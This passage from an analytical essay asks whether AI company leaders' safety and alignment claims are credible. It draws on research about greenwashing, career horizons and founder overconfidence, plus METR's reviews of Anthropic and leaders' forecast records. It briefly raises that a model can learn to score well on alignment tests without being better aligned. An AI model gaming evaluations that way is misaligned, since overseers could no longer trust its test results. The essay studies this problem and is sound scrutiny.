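METR later had much more access when it examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it was more pessimistic than Anthropic about how close trouble might be, and thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

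Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason. METR could at least report the redactions and describe in general terms what kinds of evidence they covered.

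*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough to be one. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. These are good reasons to discount METR's agreement that the risk is low, but not its criticisms, since an evaluator with friends at Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate the company's faults.

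Even a completely independent evaluator would struggle to check claims like these. Cotra points out that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. When a model's score on an alignment test improves, it's hard to tell whether the model is better aligned or has only learned to do well on the test. An auditor measuring a factory's emissions doesn't have this problem, because the factory can't learn to produce misleading readings.

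## Do the environmental findings apply to AI leaders?

In China, companies greenwash more when their managers are near the end of their careers, but this doesn't fit the heads of the main AI companies, who are mostly far from retirement. Overconfidence is a more plausible worry because these leaders are founders. However, the usual test for overconfidence barely works on founders, and there are too few AI leaders for the statistical methods that environmental researchers use.

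### Years left, years served and control

The table gives the leaders' ages in December 2026. The last column uses the decision-horizon formula with the median CEO age (57) and tenure (six years) from the earlier example.

| Leader | Age | Years in charge | Years to 65 | Decision horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 41 | 7 | 24 | 15 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 43 | 5 | 22 | 15 |
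| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 50 | 16 | 15 | −3 |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | 55 | 24 | 10 | −16 |

All four founded or co-founded the company they run, though Hassabis later sold his to Google. Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026.

By this formula, Musk is the closest to leaving, which is almost certainly wrong because his long service is a sign of control. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, which the company filed before selling shares to the public in June 2026, only a majority of its Class B shares can remove him, and he would hold about 91.6% of them.

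Amodei is also fairly secure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, though a separate trust generally elects most of the directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, because together with the employees they can overrule the trust. Altman's position has been less secure. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, then brought him back within days.

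In the earlier model of a dated pledge, job security makes a founder more likely to be around when a promise fails, but also gives the founder less to fear from the board. Suppose the chance of leaving is 3% a year instead of 14%, and the penalty for failure is 1.5 instead of 5. A three-year pledge with a 60% chance of failing then has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.97³, or about 0.82. That is below the benefit of 1, so the founder makes the pledge, unlike the realistic executive in the original model, whose expected penalty was 1.91.

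The research on tenure is also hard to apply to AI leaders. American companies with newer CEOs disclosed more about their social responsibility, perhaps because investors were still forming an opinion of the CEO. That explanation doesn't fit Musk, because investors had formed an opinion of him long before he started an AI company.

Selling shares could give even a young founder a short horizon. Edmans and colleagues found that investment grew more slowly when CEOs' equity was about to vest. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders plan to sell shares in its public offering, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The IPO filing leaves the amounts blank. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei will also receive new stock units, some of which depend on his staying and some on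 the listing. The co-founders have committed to giving 80% of their shares to charity, which weakens the personal financial motive, though a founder who wants to fund a particular cause may still want the shares to be worth a lot.

Musk agreed not to sell any shares for 366 days after the date of the prospectus. Two of his awards, together about 1.3 billion shares, vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and meets another goal. For one award, the goal is a colony of a million people on Mars, and for the other, it is data centres beyond Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. These awards, which don't depend on safety, give him a reason to think decades ahead, but also to say things that raise the share price.

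If short horizons lead AI leaders to overstate their claims about alignment, we should expect them to do so around share sales rather than retirements. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Safety leads who leave first

The retirement finding applies to the people who run safety teams only if they expected to leave soon when they made their promises. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left ten months into its four-year goal, but there is no sign that they expected to leave when they committed to it.

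Safety leads also have more reason than retiring CEOs to worry about looking foolish, because they may keep working in the same field. Leike, for example, went on to do similar work at Anthropic, among people who knew what he had promised. Career concerns should therefore make safety leads more careful about what they promise.

Like CEOs who make net-zero pledges and then leave, Sutskever and Leike were no longer there to pursue the goal they had set. But a steel company's CEO usually has a large say over both the pledge and the budget, whereas Sutskever and Leike didn't control enough of OpenAI's computing power to pursue their scientific goal. Altman, who ran the company that failed to provide that computing power, stayed. A study of career horizons in AI should therefore look at whoever controls the budget as well as whoever signs the announcement.

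### Why the options test fails on founders

The option-holding measure is based on how long CEOs keep their stock options, but founders mostly own ordinary shares, which they can't sell on an open market while their company is private. They may also keep their shares to retain control.

Musk is the exception, because he has roughly 350 million options with an exercise price of $8.39, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trillionaire Milestone Is Step Closer With SpaceX Filing* (2026). SpaceX sold its shares to the public at $135, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026), so the options were then about 1,500% in the money. Musk looks far more than just overconfident by Malmendier and Tate's standards, since their threshold is 67% and the median option that their Longholders kept was 253% in the money.

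But SpaceX shares had no public market until June 2026, and Musk can't sell his until the middle of 2027. The options also cover only about 5% of the 6.4 billion shares attributed to him, so cashing them in would barely spread his risk. They are for Class B shares, which elect a majority of the directors, so he has a reason to keep them even if he expects the price to fall. Researchers could start to apply the test after these restrictions end, but they would still have to separate confidence from a desire for control.

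Less information is available about the others. Lichtenberg's figures for Amodei include about 2.2 million options, less than 1% of his stake of 240.6 million shares, and the ownership table doesn't list their exercise prices. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The company filed confidentially to go public in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, notes that Altman's extensive personal investments could create conflicts of interest. If OpenAI does business with companies he has invested in, he could profit from its growth without owning any OpenAI options. Hassabis runs a division of Alphabet, and American companies have to publish detailed pay figures for only a few top executives.

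The SpaceX filing has more direct evidence about the accuracy of Musk's public claims. In March 2026 a jury found for investors over two statements he had made in 2022 about buying Twitter, but not over a third, and he has challenged the result. The Securities and Exchange Commission had earlier alleged that his 2018 posts about taking Tesla private were false and misleading, and he settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Both cases concern takeovers, not AI, and neither shows whether he is overconfident.

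### Are founders more overconfident?

Research on founders in general gives some reason to expect overconfidence. Busenitz and Barney (1997), in *Differences between entrepreneurs and managers in large organizations*, asked entrepreneurs and managers questions such as which of two causes of death was more common, and how sure they were of each answer. The entrepreneurs were more overconfident. Forbes (2005), in *Are some entrepreneurs more overconfident than others?*, found that among people managing new companies, founders were more overconfident than non-founders.

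*Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) found a similar pattern in S&P 1500 companies, so those results may not be limited to small companies. Founder CEOs used more optimistic language than professional CEOs on Twitter and in earnings calls, issued more earnings forecasts that turned out too high, and handled their stock options as if they thought the market undervalued their companies. The forecasts are the best evidence because they can be checked against results, but they were about profits, not the environment or safety.

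Successful founders are also an unusual group. Suppose 1,000 founders are each 90% sure of success, and 50 succeed. The group is badly overconfident, yet each of the 50 can say that the doubters were wrong. AI's leaders are like the 50, and we can't tell from their success alone whether they had good reasons for their confidence or were lucky.

### Their record on capabilities

AI leaders make many dated forecasts about what AI will be able to do, and some of the dates have passed. Several websites track these forecasts. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* attributes six statements to Musk and two each to Altman and Amodei, but it includes only misses, so it doesn't show how often any of them was right.

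The small sample below includes successes. It draws partly on verdicts from two informal websites, Intelligibberish (*AI Predictions Six Months Later*, 2026) and Inhumain (*AI Prediction Scorecard*).

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: OpenAI will release GPT-5 | 2025 | Summer 2025 | Hit |
| Altman: an OpenAI model may become the best competitive programmer | February 2025 | End of 2025 | Partial hit |
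| Altman: AI will likely produce novel insights | June 2025 | 2026 | Hit |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Miss |
| Musk: AI will be smarter than any single human | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Miss |
| Musk: artificial general intelligence (AGI) | November 2024 | 2026 | Open |
| Amodei: "powerful AI" | October 2024 | 2026 to 2027 | Open |
| Hassabis: AGI | 2023 | 2028 to 2033 | Open |

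The programming forecast was partly right. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved every problem at a university world final, which no human team did, but one contest isn't enough to show who is best. The forecast about novel insights came true when AI systems produced new mathematical proofs.

With half a point for the partial hit, the leaders scored 2.5 out of 5, or 50%. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, scored 57% by the same method on 69 forecasts. The questions were different and five is a tiny sample, so this doesn't show that the leaders are worse forecasters. Even three clear hits out of five would be compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

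The hits and misses aren't equally informative either. Altman could make the GPT-5 forecast come true by releasing a model and calling it GPT-5. Both missed forecasts gave dates that were too early, as we would expect from optimists. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so Amodei was more wrong about the date than about the direction.

Many forecasts are too vague to grade. Amodei said that human-level AI "could come as early as 2026" (Fortune, 2025), and a claim that something could happen is almost impossible to prove wrong. Inhumain nevertheless marks a similar "could be" from Altman, about AGI by 2025, as a miss. Keenable points out that terms such as AGI have no universal measure. We also cannot calculate calibration from these forecasts because they do not state probabilities.

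Even a much better record would be weak evidence about alignment, because overestimation on one task barely predicted overestimation on another in Li, Hale and Moore's experiments. Nothing suggests that AI leaders' errors carry over more reliably from one task to another.

AI leaders also have advantages in forecasting capabilities that they may lack in forecasting alignment. They see unreleased models months before the public does, and each new model lets them check their last forecast. They may not be able to check whether anyone can align a superintelligence until someone builds one. A leader can also be too optimistic about capabilities while being pessimistic about safety. If Amodei expects powerful AI too soon, he will think researchers have less time to align it than they really have.

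### How alignment differs from cutting emissions

Some writers have compared AI companies' safety claims with greenwashing. In the 2022 post *Safetywashing*, Adam Scholl described how the oil company Chevron spent little on a butterfly preserve and millions on advertising it, and warned that AI companies might do something similar with safety. Ren and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Safetywashing*, found that scores on many AI safety tests rise as models become generally more capable, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one.

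Neither of these works is about CEOs' ages, tenure or overconfidence. No published study seems to have applied the environmental research on those traits to AI leaders, and nobody seems to have published an argument against doing so. Such an argument would be easy to write, because the two problems are so different.

A steel company knows broadly how to cut its emissions. If the new furnaces cost $2 billion and the company has set aside $200 million, an outsider can already call its pledge unrealistic. Nobody knows what solving alignment would cost, so we can't tell whether an AI company is spending enough. The nearest equivalent to the furnace budget is a promise of resources, such as OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to alignment. A company can measure that just as easily, although OpenAI left the terms vague.

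Alignment results are also harder to measure than environmental ones. Researchers have no agreed performance score from which to calculate a claims gap, and no track record like the one Jiang and colleagues compiled for emissions targets.

AI leaders are also unusual in warning that their own products may be catastrophic. A measure of positive talk, like the one He and colleagues used for earnings calls, would count Amodei's optimism about interpretability but miss his warnings that time may be short.

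Failure may also affect AI leaders after they leave the job. A retired CEO will hardly notice if the old company misses its emissions target, but a leader who believes that misaligned AI could kill everyone has reason to fear failure even in retirement. This should discourage leaders from knowingly exaggerating, but it does less to restrain overconfident leaders, because they don't expect to fail.

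There are too few leaders for any statistical test to be reliable. Suppose overconfident leaders overstate 60% of the time and others 40%, which is a big difference by the standards of this research. If we compared two of each, the overconfident pair would overstate more often only 48% of the time, the other pair would do so 18% of the time, and the rest would be ties. So even if overconfidence has a large effect, we probably couldn't detect it by comparing the leaders in the first table.

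The findings about boards may be easier to apply. In Su and Sauerwald's study, the outside directors who seemed to restrain overconfident CEOs had both relevant expertise and a financial stake. Anthropic intends the trustees who elect most of its directors to have expertise in areas including AI safety, but no financial stake in the company. The trustees would therefore have at most one of the two traits, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. But financial stakes may work differently at an AI company, where a director with shares could lose money if the company slows down for safety.

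### Other reasons to sound confident

An AI leader can make a confident statement for reasons other than overconfidence or a short career horizon. The explanations below can all be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Missed deadlines, and little change of mind afterwards |
| Short horizon | Deadlines soon after an expected departure or share sale |
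| Fundraising | More confidence before investments, and in front of investors |
| Recruiting | Descriptions of the problem as hard but solvable, especially when hiring |
| Competition | Bold claims soon after a rival's |
| Private evidence | More confidence among outsiders who get access |
| Sincere updating | Confidence that falls as well as rises with new results |

Fundraising is the motive people most often suspect. Fortune reported in 2025 that many researchers saw AI leaders' predictions as marketing spin that helps justify enormous investments. Those predictions were about capabilities, but Mowshowitz sees something similar in Anthropic's share-listing document. He thinks it plays down the danger and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, a month after Amodei publicly called for slower progress. The different tone for investors fits the fundraising explanation.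 But companies also have a legal reason to warn investors, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts 94 pages of risks in the same document.

Recruiting is easier to document because companies admit to it. In its *S-1/A#1*, SpaceX calls its goal of making life multiplanetary "the ultimate mission-driven filter and retention tool". OpenAI's Superalignment announcement also invited researchers to apply. Its four-year goal makes sense in a job advertisement, since few talented people want to work on a problem that is hopeless or already solved.

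If competition were the main reason, we would expect rivals to answer one another's safety claims with bolder ones. Altman and Musk instead responded favourably to Amodei's proposed slowdown. This is only one case, though, and a slowdown may have suited companies that were behind.

METR's reviews offer a rough test of the private-evidence explanation. If Anthropic's confidence rested on strong evidence that it couldn't publish, seeing more of that evidence should have reassured METR's reviewers. Instead, the unpublished examples made them think less of Anthropic's monitoring. Private evidence may still explain confidence about other things, such as how capable the next model will be.

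The evidence for sincere updating is stronger. Leike became more optimistic about alignment during 2025, but Amodei later called for a slowdown and Anthropic raised its risk rating. This doesn't rule out overconfidence, because people can change their minds honestly and be too sure each time.
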